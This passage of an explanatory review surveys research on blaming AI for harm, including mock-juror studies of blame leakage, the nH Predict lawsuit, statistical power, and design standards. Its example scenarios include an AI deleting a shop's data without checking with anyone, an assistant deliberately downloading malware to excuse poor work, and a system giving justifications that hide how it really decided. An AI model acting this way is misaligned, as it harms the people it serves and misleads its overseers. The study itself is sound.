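The two sets of findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one, while Dong and Bocian compared people's judgments of themselves with their judgments of others. Nyilasy and colleagues made both comparisons in their fourth experiment. Participants with an AI teammate gave themselves 8.5 points less responsibility than they gave another employee, and with a human teammate the gap was 9.8 points, so they favoured themselves about equally in both cases.

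### When the AI's share has to go to someone else

Participants in an experiment can blame an AI as much as they like, but a court can't find an AI legally at fault because it is not a legal person. It cannot be a defendant or pay compensation. A jury deciding who must pay for an injury can divide fault only among people and organizations, so jurors who think the AI was partly at fault have to give its share to somebody else.

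Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree as mock jurors and taught them a simplified legal test of fault. Under this test, a party is at fault if it did not take reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened without its action, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four stories in which someone had lost $100,000.

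Participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again among the other three. Of the 190 participants whose answers passed a check in both stories, 69 (36%) had given the AI some fault in at least one story. Overall, the AI received some fault in 97 of 389 judgments.

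People who saw more agency or experience in the AI systems they used every day gave the AI only slightly more fault, and both correlations could be due to chance. Some participants held the AI to the same standard of care as everyone else. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting a shop's data without checking with anyone first. Another gave it less because the company sets the limits on what it can do.

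In one story, an author emails his unpublished novel to some friends. One of them, an editor, uploads it to an AI for feedback. The company that runs the AI trains it on users' files unless they opt out, and the AI later reproduces long passages for strangers, who post them online. The author's publisher then cancels his $100,000 book deal.

Three participants each initially assigned 10% of the fault to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI, but each then did something different with the AI's 15%.

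| Division of fault | Author (victim) | Company (deployer) | Editor (user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with 15% for the AI | 10% | 40% | 35% |
| After, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| After, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| After, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Nguyen and colleagues use that division as one point of comparison and call any shift away from it absolute blame leakage. To measure it, they add up the changes in the victim's and the user's shares:

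absolute leakage = change in victim's share + change in user's share

This gives participant A 0 points, participant B 2 + 6 = 8 points, and participant C 15 + 10 = 25 points.

Participant B's answer may not show any wish to protect the company. When the AI drops out, the other three shares add up to only 85%, and the simplest way to bring them back to 100% is to divide each by 0.85. The author's 10% becomes 11.8%, the company's 40% becomes 47.1% and the editor's 35% becomes 41.2%, which is what participant B entered after rounding. Proportional blame leakage is any further shift to the victim or the user:

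proportional leakage = (victim's new share − victim's rescaled share) + (user's new share − user's rescaled share)

For participant B this is zero. For participant C it is (25 − 11.8) + (45 − 41.2), or about 17 points. Participant C had originally blamed the company most, but now gave it less fault.

The difference can cost the victim a lot of money. Under a common American rule, the court reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault. The author would get up to $90,000 under participant A's division and up to $75,000 under participant C's. If each defendant also owes only its own share and the editor has no money, the author would collect only the company's share, which is $55,000 under A's division and $30,000 under C's.

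Nguyen and colleagues found absolute leakage in 71 of the 97 judgments that gave the AI some fault (73%). They found proportional leakage in 26 of 95 (27%), excluding two judgments that gave the AI all the fault and so left no other shares to rescale. The larger figure depends on the view that a company should answer for everything its AI does. There are good arguments for that view, including that employers generally answer for their employees, but a participant who only rescaled the shares wasn't shielding anyone.

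Even the lower figure may overstate the problem. In two of the four stories, the company did nothing that caused the harm. In one, a man with kidney disease ignores the AI's warning to see a doctor and is injured by fasting, which his friend, not the AI, had recommended. A participant who took blame away from the AI in this story would have little reason to give it to the company. About 25 of the 97 judgments came from these two stories. The study also had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI as an option both times, so some of the shifts may just be people changing their minds.

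Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research on real jurors that suggests why people might differ. Valerie Hans found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals, which would lead them to give the AI's share to the company. But jurors were also suspicious of people who said they had been injured, which would lead them to give it to the victim. Unlike real jurors, these participants did not discuss the case before deciding.

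### What the law can do about leakage

Nguyen and colleagues propose making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable, so that a victim could collect full compensation from whichever of them could pay. This would protect the author, who is the victim here, if the AI's share of the blame went to an editor with no money, but not if it went to the author himself, because that would reduce his compensation. In 23 of the 97 judgments, only the victim's share rose above the absolute benchmark.

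One objection is that jurors might invent some fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. To test this, the researchers told some participants about rules under which a small change in fault would greatly change the payment and showed them the amounts as they entered their answers. Participants moved across such a threshold in only 10 of 258 judgments, and those who did rarely mentioned the money. One participant raised the company's fault from 10% to exactly the 51% required, explaining that the company might have assured the editor that the manuscript would be safe, although the story included no such assurance.

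The European Union's strict liability rules for products, by contrast, don't require a victim to prove that the company was negligent. They apply to AI products released from 9 December 2026. Under them, it matters less whether jurors or judges think the company or the machine was careless.

### The nH Predict dispute

A lawsuit over health insurance shows how much can depend on who made a decision. In 2023, families of patients who had died sued the American insurer UnitedHealth Group over an algorithm called nH Predict. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) reports the families' allegations that the algorithm denied care doctors had approved, and that the company knew the algorithm had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and maintains that nH Predict was only a guide and that human reviewers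 made every coverage decision. The case was still going on in April 2026.

In its defence, the company attributes the decisions to its own reviewers instead of blaming its algorithm. People who accept this would probably blame the reviewers more, as participants did when a bank employee worked with an AI. The reviewers would then be the moral crumple zone. But the law generally adds an employee's fault to the employer's, so shifting blame to the reviewers would not by itself reduce what the company owes. No similar rule automatically assigns the fault that jurors see in an algorithm to anyone.

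Killoran and Park argue that institutions should not dismiss blame directed at an AI as scapegoating, even though an AI can't be responsible. They think such blame can help investigators find the human failure behind the harm. People who say they have no idea how a system reached its decision may have found a failure to explain it. A nurse who says she could not overrule the system has a complaint about whoever took that power away from her. Outrage that a system was allowed to do such a thing raises doubts about the standards for building and using it.

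This is an opinion article, and Killoran and Park have not tested whether such complaints lead investigators to the right people. The mock jurors' answers give some reason to doubt it, because many jurors saw a fault in the AI, but when they had to name a human or a company instead, they often gave part of the blame to the user or the victim. People's blame of an AI may be a useful reason to start an investigation, but it doesn't reliably show who should pay.

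### One AI's misdeed and the reputation of the rest

Blame can also spread to other machines that had no part in the harm. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) uses a story about an office assistant, either a human or an AI, that deliberately downloads malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Its coworkers can't do their jobs properly, and many get into trouble. In a neutral version, the assistant downloads ordinary software and nothing goes wrong.

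Participants rated how likely the assistant and others like it were to act immorally. In the first study (720 people), the group was either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants. In the second (684 people), the assistant was named Ezal, and the groups were AIs in general and humans in general. The table shows the average ratings of each group on a 1 to 7 scale.

| Group that participants rated | After neutral behaviour | After the misdeed | Change |
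|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

One assistant's misdeed lowered people's opinion of all assistants of the same kind, and the drop did not differ significantly between human and AI assistants. In the second study, the misdeed lowered people's opinion of AIs in general but not of humans in general. It also made participants less inclined to think that AIs deserve moral concern, with the average falling from 4.28 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale.

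The double standard that Manoli and colleagues describe, in which people judge AIs more harshly than humans, appears only in how far people generalize from one misdeed. Even after reading about it, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to act immorally than humans in general. Their opinion of humanity was already low, and reading about one human assistant's misdeed changed it little. They also thought the individual AI was less likely to do wrong again than the individual human. In the first study, they rated this likelihood at 4.53 for the chatbot and 5.30 for the human, although the researchers write in their discussion that people judged the chatbot more harshly.

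Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see humans as varied and AIs as much alike. They cite Longoni and colleagues, who found that people generalized an algorithm's mistake in a government welfare programme to other algorithms more than they generalized a human's mistake to other humans. But Manoli and colleagues did not measure how similar participants thought AIs were. Unlike their first study, their second gave the assistant a name, used much broader groups and asked every participant about both humans and AIs, so it can't show which change mattered.

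Generalizing from one AI to others is sometimes more reasonable than generalizing from one person to others, because different AI products can run on the same underlying model. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for example, used OpenAI's GPT-4. A flaw in the model could appear in every product built on it, while a system with a different model and different training might not share it. Participants knew only that Ezal was "a smart artificial assistant", so they couldn't tell which other AIs deserved suspicion.

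## How firm the evidence is: pooled studies, sample sizes and real punishment

The gaps in blame found so far range from 2.6 points out of 100, for drivers in a national sample, to 40 points, for carrying out an order to hack a bank. In some studies people blamed the machine more than the human, and in others they blamed it less. Pooling many studies can help make sense of these mixed results, because chance differences between studies tend to cancel out.

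### Pooled studies

In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 162 studies in which people dealt with either a machine or a human who played the same role and performed equally well. The machines included chatbots, virtual characters and robots. The team pooled 468 results from 146 of the studies.

The table shows four of the pooled differences. Each is the average response to the machine minus the average response to the human, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The range is the 95% confidence interval, which gives plausible values for the average difference.

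| Response | Difference | Range | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency that people saw in the partner | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 |
| Responsibility that people gave the partner | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
| People's own moral engagement | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Trust, as shown by behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.51 means about 70% of the ratings for human partners are above the average rating for machines.

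These figures cover only part of the question about wrongdoing. People in these studies took part in the interaction, for example as customers or players in a game, or imagined doing so. Zhou and colleagues left out studies of observers, who make the judgments in most research on machine wrongdoing. Their measure of responsibility covers credit as well as blame. Moral engagement describes how people behaved towards their partner and whether they felt guilty, so it is weak evidence of how they would judge a partner who did wrong.

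Alice's creators' explanation was that people see less agency in machines and therefore judge them differently. The result for agency supports the first step of that explanation, but the averages can't show that seeing less agency causes people to assign less responsibility.

The results behind the average for responsibility also vary widely, and about 82% of that variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. One difference is whether people imagined the interaction or took part in it. The gap in responsibility was −0.63 in the nine studies where they imagined it, and −0.19 and not significant in the three where they interacted in real time. All the imagined interactions were online and all the real ones were in laboratories, so either feature could explain the contrast. With only three studies, the gap in real interactions could plausibly be anything from −0.59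 to 0.21. Still, the contrast is a reason for caution about a field that relies so heavily on imagined events.

### Paying to punish

People can rate someone as blameworthy for free, but in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) made participants pay to punish real behaviour. Sixty people first chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some had read advice from a human or GPT-4 to make either the selfish or the generous choice.

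A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. They knew who or what had written the advice and what it recommended, but did not read the advice itself. For each choice, they could spend up to 20 of their own 70 points on punishment, and every point they spent took three from the person who had made the choice. A hundred points were worth £4.

Participants spent an average of 5.41 points to punish a selfish person who had received no advice. The table shows what they spent when the person had received advice.

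| Advice that the selfish person had received | Written by a human | Written by an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

People judged a selfish choice less harshly if it followed selfish advice, and more harshly if it went against generous advice. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI made no significant difference. Leib and colleagues had expected selfish advice from a human to be the better excuse, because people could shift more of the responsibility to a human adviser.

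The responsibility ratings did follow that pattern. Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all with the person who chose) to 100 (all with the adviser). When someone had followed selfish advice, a human adviser received 37.8 points and an AI adviser 35.7. The difference was significant (p = 0.036), but the analysis was exploratory. The gap is smaller than in the bank teams that Nyilasy and colleagues studied, where participants didn't know which teammate had made the mistake.

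Requiring people to give up something of their own to punish a wrong shows whether they care enough to do so, and discourages them from expressing disapproval just to look good. In this experiment, 155 of the 633 participants never spent a point on punishment, yet their ratings of human and AI advisers showed much the same pattern as everyone else's. People can therefore express opinions in ratings that they would not act on.

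Leib and colleagues offer several reasons why the ratings and the punishments might differ. People may not have thought the extra responsibility was worth paying for. The rating scale also made them compare the two parties, while the punishment task focused their attention on one.

The two measures may still be consistent. With human advisers, people who followed selfish advice were given about 22 points less responsibility and 1.9 points less punishment than people who ignored generous advice. At that rate, the two-point difference in responsibility between human and AI advisers should change punishment by only about 0.2 points, too little for the experiment to detect.

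The stakes were also low. Participants spent an average of about 21 pence to punish a selfish choice, and only one in ten of them had a decision carried out. More importantly, every wrongdoer was human and nobody could punish the advisers. So the experiment shows how people punish someone who follows an AI's advice, but not whether they would pay to punish an AI. To test that, researchers would have to decide what an AI can lose and who would actually bear the loss.

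People may also separate blame from payment when they judge the humans behind a machine. Nguyen and colleagues describe a study in which participants held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. Ratings of responsibility may therefore poorly predict the compensation people would demand.

### How many people a study needs

The power of a study is its chance of finding a significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The example here is a gap between 71% and 62%, roughly the drop in approval when Chen and Xie mentioned the engineers behind the robot. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

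n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages, written as 0.71 and 0.62. The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 from the target of 80% power. The part in square brackets measures how much individual answers vary. With the numbers filled in:

n = 7.84 × (0.206 + 0.236) ÷ 0.0081 ≈ 430

The study therefore needs about 430 people in each group, or 860 in total. Halving the gap would roughly quadruple the number needed, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the gap.

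Chen and Xie had about 250 people in each group, which gives a 57% chance of detecting a gap of this size. They detected it, but even if the gap is real and as large as they measured, an exact repeat of their study would miss it more than four times in ten.

Many earlier studies were smaller. The first mine experiment had 127 people across its human and robot versions, and the two versions differed by about eight points in permissibility. If that is the true gap, a study of that size would have only about a one-in-six chance of producing a statistically significant result.

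Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With about 64 people in each group, a gap must reach roughly 16 points to be significant. If the true gap is eight points, every significant result will be at least twice the true size. Researchers who base their sample size on such a result will recruit too few people, and some of their replications will fail, as Malle and Scheutz's did.

The same problem affects studies that use rating scales. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado calculated that they needed 64 people per group to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. That was reasonable for their scenario, where the gaps in blame were very large. But in the American mine studies, the average effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation. A study with 64 people per group would detect an effect of that size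 less than a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 250 people per group.

Researchers often base their sample sizes on earlier studies. In *The Double Standard of Ownership*, Washington and Friedman (2025) compared judgments of robots and their owners, including in a scenario where a robot attacks a man who enters its owner's backyard. Participants blamed the owner more than the robot when the man was an elderly neighbour with dementia, but praised the robot more than the owner when the man was a criminal. The researchers aimed for about 100 people per group because earlier studies with similar designs had done so. They reported over 99% power to detect medium effects, but only 54% to 66% for small ones.

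### When "no difference" means something

A study with low power often finds no significant difference even when one exists. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "non-significant" results*, call reporting non-significant results as "no difference" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost always because a result was not significant.

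An equivalence test can provide evidence that two groups are nearly the same. Researchers first choose the smallest difference that would matter, ideally before they collect data. They then run two tests, one to rule out a difference that large in favour of the first group and one to rule it out in favour of the second. If both succeed, any remaining difference is too small to matter by that standard. In practice, researchers check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the chosen limits.

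In Chen and Xie's comparison of the repairman and the plain robot, for example, the 90% interval for the difference in permissibility runs from roughly 7 points in the repairman's favour to 7 in the robot's. If only gaps of 10 points or more matter, we can conclude that people hold the two to the same norm of permissibility. The result doesn't rule out a 5-point gap, and a study would need about 1,400 people per group to have an 80% chance of doing so.

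For judgments of what each agent should do, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about 1 point in the repairman's favour to 12 in the robot's. The difference is not statistically significant, but the interval also extends beyond the 10-point limit for equivalence, so the question remains open.

For rating scales, the table shows how many people each group needs for 80% power. The last column comes from Lakens and assumes no true difference.

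| Difference in standard deviations | People per group to detect it | People per group to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 70 |
| 0.3 | 176 | 191 |
| 0.2 | 394 | 429 |
| 0.1 | 1,571 | 1,713 |

Some findings of no difference are much firmer than others. Leib and colleagues planned their experiment to detect a difference of one punishment point. For people who followed selfish advice, the difference between AI and human advisers was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.30, so they can rule out a one-point difference. The crash study in which the gap in blame closed after participants learned five facts had more than 2,600 participants. If about half of them judged each kind of driver, any remaining gap is probably no more than a tenth of a standard deviation. The smaller studies that found no difference can't rule out a gap that small.

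Two countries can also falsely appear to differ when a result is significant in one but not the other. Earp and colleagues found that the way someone had produced a harmful blog post, with or without AI, affected blame in China (p = 0.050) but not significantly in the United States (p = 0.128). The method explained about 2% of the variation in blame in both countries, and the Chinese sample was simply larger (about 309 people versus 231). To show that the countries differ, researchers would have to test the difference between the two effects directly.

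### Invented stories and narrow samples

Larger samples reduce chance error, but they can't correct for an unrepresentative story. *Innocence over utilitarianism* had thousands of participants, so its main result is unlikely to be due to chance. But all its experiments concern rescue dilemmas, and people might judge a machine that sorts job applications quite differently. Even small changes can matter. In the mine story, new wording removed the difference between how people judged the human and the robot. In research on the moral function, a different set of stories and a new rating scale reversed the sign of a coefficient.

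Chen and Xie also point out that a written story leaves out a machine's voice, movements and physical presence, all of which can affect moral judgments. Yes-or-no answers don't show how torn people feel. Participants also have no stake in the outcome, unlike someone whose mother was hit by a self-driving car.

Most participants have been American or British. Komatsu and colleagues note that all earlier studies in their line of research used people in the United States. Zhou and colleagues found mainly Western samples, some from East Asia, and none from Africa or South America. People in at least some non-English-speaking countries are also willing to hold machines responsible. In Kneer and Christen's study, people from the United States, Japan and Germany on average rated the AI's responsibility for the bombing above the midpoint of the scale.

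### Imagined robots and experienced users

Studies in 2015 and 2021 described robots far more capable than any machine of the time. The first was a repair robot that could weigh four lives against one, and the second was a farm manager that formed hypotheses about what people think and feel. Participants had no experience of such machines, so they may have relied on films or on what the researchers seemed to expect. Zhou and colleagues reviewed real interactions, but most of these involved older software or a hidden human operator, and no study of generative AI met their criteria.

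People who now give work to AI agents every day have seen what these systems can do. They could blame an AI more for an accident if they have seen it handle harder tasks and so expect it to prevent accidents, or less if they have seen it fail at easy tasks.

Chen and Xie provide one of the few comparisons of heavy and light AI users. They asked participants how much they knew about AI, how often they used it and whether they had any training in it. None of this made a detectable difference to how participants responded to the different versions of the mine story (p = 0.699 for permissibility and 0.344 for what the agent should do). But the analysis was exploratory, and the study was too small to test this reliably. If mentioning the engineers lowered approval by nine points among light users and not at all among heavy users, detecting that difference with 80% power would take over 800 people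 in each of four groups, more than three times the study's total. In the study of Norwegian technology workers, however, the gap in outrage was larger among those who knew more about AI.

There is even less evidence on whether these judgments have changed over time. Zhou and colleagues found no robust effect of publication year on responsibility, but they had only 12 studies of responsibility, and their review ends in 2024. *From tools to thieves* (2025) draws on monthly, nationally representative surveys in which Americans offered 12,000 metaphors for AI. These surveys track how people see AI, but not whom they blame when it causes harm.

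The metaphor study recommends following the same people over time to see whether using AI changes their views, and this would also suit research on blame. Comparing heavy and light users can't show whether experience changes people's judgments or people who already judge machines leniently are more willing to use them. Surveying the same people before and after they start working with an AI agent, alongside a similar group who do not, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

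## Designing, explaining and evaluating AI behaviour that people will hold to account

Companies have to decide how an AI system should behave before anyone can judge it. The benchmark in much research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, is what a human should do in the same situation. That benchmark is questionable if people expect machines to act differently from humans, or react differently when a machine does what a human should do.

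Researchers have tested some of the advice designers could draw from this work by comparing a recommended practice with an alternative. The rest is inferred from related results and needs more caution.

### Three standards to choose from

Chen and Xie describe three targets that a designer could aim for.

| Target | What the designer asks | In the mine train story |
|---|---|---|
| Human | How should a human act here? | Should a repairman divert the train? |
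| AI | How should an AI act here? | Should a robot divert the train? |
| Designer | How should someone program an AI to act here? | Should engineers program a robot to divert the train? |

Designing AI to follow human norms is the most familiar approach, but it doesn't account for differences between humans and machines in emotion, speed and information. Designing it to follow norms specific to machines can account for these differences, but somebody first has to work out what those norms are. People might demand that a machine save the most lives because it calculates better than a human. They might also release it from duties that presuppose human dignity or intentions.

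When people judge the designer, they are judging a decision made earlier. A repairman at a switch has seconds to act, while an engineer has time, resources and a chance to reflect. The engineer also writes a rule that applies to every future case, so people may reasonably demand more of the engineer.

Behaviour that meets one target can fail another, because people may accept what a robot does when they think of it as acting alone but object when they learn that somebody programmed it that way. In Chen and Xie's experiment, approval of the sacrifice fell when the story mentioned the engineers. But a majority still favoured it under all three targets, so a designer who followed majority opinion would have built the same robot each time. The choice of target matters most where opinion is more evenly divided.

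When people want an AI to follow different values from a human, a difference called a value fork, designers find it harder to avoid choosing which values to build in. In Kneer and Viehoff's study of allocating scarce resources, people more often wanted fairness put above the greatest total benefit when the decision-maker was an AI than when it was a human.

Suppose a health service has 100 doses of a drug and two districts with equally many patients. Sending every dose to the district with better hospitals would save 60 people, while dividing the doses equally would save 50. Some people would accept the first plan from a human official but want an AI to choose the second. A designer who builds the AI to do what they want gives up ten lives for a fairer division, while one who applies the human standard to the AI saves those ten people but divides the doses less fairly.

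Kneer and Viehoff's result doesn't show which of these is right, because the share of people who prefer fairness can be higher for an AI than for a human and still be under half for both. Chen and Xie also acknowledge that surveys of moral opinion can identify considerations that matter but can't establish moral truths.

People may want the AI to be fairer than an official because they see its choice as a policy that will apply to everyone, and the official's choice as a single decision. If so, they should demand the same fairness from an official who writes a standing rule. Researchers could test this by adding such an official to the comparison.

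### The case for one standard and the case for several

The simplest argument for judging humans and machines by the same standard is that a pedestrian suffers the same injury whether a human or a computer was driving. A lower standard for machines would also reward companies for replacing people with software. If the public gets less angry when an algorithm discriminates against female job applicants than when a person does, employers have a reason to use an algorithm to avoid criticism.

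Holding machines to a higher standard can also do harm. Suppose that automated cars would kill 50 pedestrians a year in a city where human drivers kill 100. If people find deaths caused by machines so much worse that they ban the cars, 50 more pedestrians will die each year than if the cars had replaced human drivers.

Malle and colleagues argue in their drone study that moral machines, if anyone builds them at all, should meet the highest ethical demands, even though humans often don't. People excuse a frightened pilot partly because nobody can redesign human fear, but a company chooses how its drone responds to danger, so the same excuse is weaker for the drone. A program's fault may also be present in thousands of copies, which is a reason to take more care over it than over one person's bad habit.

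Part of this disagreement comes from how people describe the standard. The rule "take the care you are able to take" requires a faster reaction from a car with radar than from a human driver, but someone who applies it to both is using a single standard. The same is true of a rule that requires more caution when a decision will affect more people.

A useful check is to imagine a human with the machine's sensors, information and reach. If we would still judge that human differently from the machine, we need to justify the difference. Each time designers hold a machine to a different standard from a human, they could record which difference in ability, information or scale justifies it. This recommendation is an inference, since no experiment has tested whether such a record improves decisions or makes people accept them.

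### Whether blaming an AI has a point

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) describes a philosophical dispute over whether people should blame machines as they blame humans, which a common standard might seem to require. Some philosophers object that machines lack the moral understanding to deserve blame and can't feel what it is to harm someone. Others regard blame as a social practice in which people react to a wrong first and consider the wrongdoer's mind later, if at all.

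Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, separate whether an AI deserves blame from whether blaming it makes sense. They consider only systems that represent how things are, have goals, and act on both. Toddlers and many animals do this too, so it doesn't show that a system deserves blame.

Their main example is a self-driving car that prioritises getting its customers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. They ask which purposes blame could still serve if people blamed the car. It could not serve retribution, which requires that blame hurt its target, because the car can't suffer. But blame could still change the car's behaviour if engineers reprogrammed it in response to complaints, or if the car itself learned from them.

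Blame has other purposes that don't depend on the car's response. When people condemn slaveholders who died long ago, they discuss what was wrong, stand up for the victims and show which norms they hold. Pedestrians who condemn the car can do the same. Blame also helps people decide whom to rely on. A government that revokes a ferry company's licence after an accident withdraws its trust, and a user can withdraw trust from an AI in much the same way. Altehenger and Menges conclude that people have some reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it.

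One objection is that blaming the AI lets its designer or company off too easily. Altehenger and Menges accept that it is sometimes better to blame only the humans. They reply that sometimes no human is at fault, and that when the real culprit isn't there, it may be important to show immediate solidarity with the victim.

The evidence of blame leakage makes the objection more serious, since mock jurors who saw a fault in an AI often shifted part of the blame to the user or the victim. Blaming the company can also serve most of the same purposes. By criticizing the company that set the car's priorities, pedestrians can still protest against those priorities and show everyone what they value. The argument therefore shows that blaming an AI isn't pointless, but it is less successful in showing that people would lose much by blaming the company instead, except perhaps where the system learns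 from what people tell it.

### Whether people want a machine to decide

Some people object to machines making moral decisions at all, whatever standard the machines follow. Bigman and Gray (2018) examined this objection in nine studies of people in the United States and Canada, reported in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. In most of the studies, participants rated whether a decision-maker, either a human or a machine, should make a certain kind of decision, whether that was appropriate, and whether it should be forbidden. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning that participants found the decision-maker more acceptable.

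| Decision | Result in the story | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole for prisoners | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Missile strike on a terrorist | Four children die and the terrorist survives | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

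People preferred the human even when the machine's decision turned out well, so they weren't objecting only because they expected bad results. Participants also saw the machines as less able to think and far less able to feel. In the studies that measured them, these perceptions statistically accounted for part or all of the gap in acceptability.

Some of the stories favoured the human. Participants read in the parole story that a prisoner's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony were important, which a supercomputer seems badly equipped to assess. The fatal surgery story and the first missile story described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion". But the gap hardly changed when Bigman and Gray removed that description from the missile story, with scores of 2.77 for the officer and 1.65 for the machine. They didn't compare moral decisions with other kinds, so the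 results may reflect a general dislike of handing important decisions to machines.

The last three studies tested ways to make the machine more acceptable. In one, 100 people chose who should decide about the child's surgery. Only 4 chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor with the computer's advice. A doctor who usually has to accept the computer's advice may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for its mistakes, but the study didn't measure this drawback.

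Giving the computer an expressive voice and having it describe its emotions raised people's ratings of its feelings from 1.14 to 1.95 out of 5. These changes did not significantly affect whether people thought the computer should decide (2.43, compared with 2.29 for a flat voice).

Bigman and Gray tested a single medical story and found that evidence of a computer's skill affected participants' responses only when they compared it directly with a doctor. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's remained 75%, 72% chose the computer. But when other participants each rated only one decision-maker, raising its success rate from 75% to 95% had no detectable effect, even though the text gave the average rate for doctors. A hospital that wants patients to consider a machine's record should therefore show it beside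 the human record and ask them to compare the two.

Resistance also depends on the machine's job. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports that consumers prefer AI to humans for checking whether others follow moral rules. Such a system applies fixed rules to every case and records each decision, which can make it look impartial. Designers could therefore let people set the rules and have AI check compliance, but this suggestion is an inference from separate studies.

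### Reasons that a machine gives

Legal and ethical proposals often call for AI systems that explain their decisions, partly so that people can hold the right humans responsible. Lima and colleagues ran three studies, with 1,153 people in total, to test whether explanations affect blame. In the first study, a simple explanation of an AI's harmful decision didn't change how much participants blamed the AI, its developers or its users.

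The explanation's content did matter if it was plainly discriminatory, such as by citing a person's race or gender. Participants then blamed the developers and users more, but not the AI. Across the three studies, unfairness mainly increased blame for developers, and harmfulness mainly increased blame for users. Neither had much effect on blame for the AI.

Participants who thought that machines are suitable targets of blame blamed the AI about as much as they blamed the humans, while the others chose not to blame it. This finding rests on written comments and correlations, because the researchers tried to vary how autonomous the AI seemed and failed. Still, it suggests that an explanation will do little to change the mind of someone who thinks that blaming software is a mistake.

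An explanation identifies what led to a decision, and a justification also gives the norms or values that the decision upheld. For example, a rescue robot could explain that it turned left because its sensors detected two people there, and justify the turn by adding that it prioritised saving the larger number of people. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 people in which justifications reduced moral disapproval of a robot, and restored trust in it, more than explanations alone did. Justifications helped even when participants disagreed with what the robot had done.

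These results are consistent with each other if people don't forgive an act just because they know what caused it. They also fit the idea that people blame a human and a machine differently because different excuses come to mind. Stating the machine's justification gives people one they might not have thought of. Malle and colleagues make the related suggestion that designers need to give a machine an explicit place among social relations and norms if people are to treat it as they treat a human. Their evidence for this was tentative, but a drone's designers could at least state who has authority over the drone.

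The reason a machine gives for its behaviour also has to be plausible for a machine. In a 2026 experiment, a team that included Vonasch, of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, studied how people react when a person or robot offers them a cookie and two dollars to eat it, and explains that it had eaten cookies with friends. People found this explanation implausible from a robot, which made them suspect hidden risks or bad intentions and accept the offer less often. The experiment measured trust, not blame, but it gives designers a tested reason not to have machines use human excuses.

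A justification can calm people and still mislead them, because a system can produce a good justification for a decision it reached in some other way. A developer that rewards the system for reducing complaints might teach it to do this. Lima and colleagues warn that powerful organizations could use explanations to shift responsibility away from themselves. They cite an earlier study in which people blamed a machine's users less after the machine explained its mistake. Developers should therefore check a justification against records of what the system did before showing it to anyone. This recommendation is an inference, because the experiments measured whether justifications calm people, not whether they help people judge correctly.

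Humanlike wording is a more obvious way for a company to draw attention away from itself, but there is only weak evidence that it works. In Joo's experiments, giving the AI a humanlike personality increased the blame it received, but reduced the company's share only when participants had to divide a fixed total. Studies of robots' appearance have mostly measured judgments of the robot or its decision, so they don't show whether giving a robot a face reduces blame for its manufacturer. It is still sensible to leave an AI's name, hobbies and feelings out of an account of an accident because they don't help explain its cause, though this advice is also an inference.

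### One incident, two reports

Suppose that an AI agent manages appointments at a heart clinic. It cancels 40 follow-up visits, and one patient misses an urgent change of medication and spends a week in hospital. Before the investigation ends, someone could describe the incident as intentional:

> The agent cancelled 40 follow-up visits to shorten the waiting list, despite having information that some of the patients might need urgent changes to their medication. One patient missed such a change and spent a week in hospital.

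Someone else could describe it as a malfunction:

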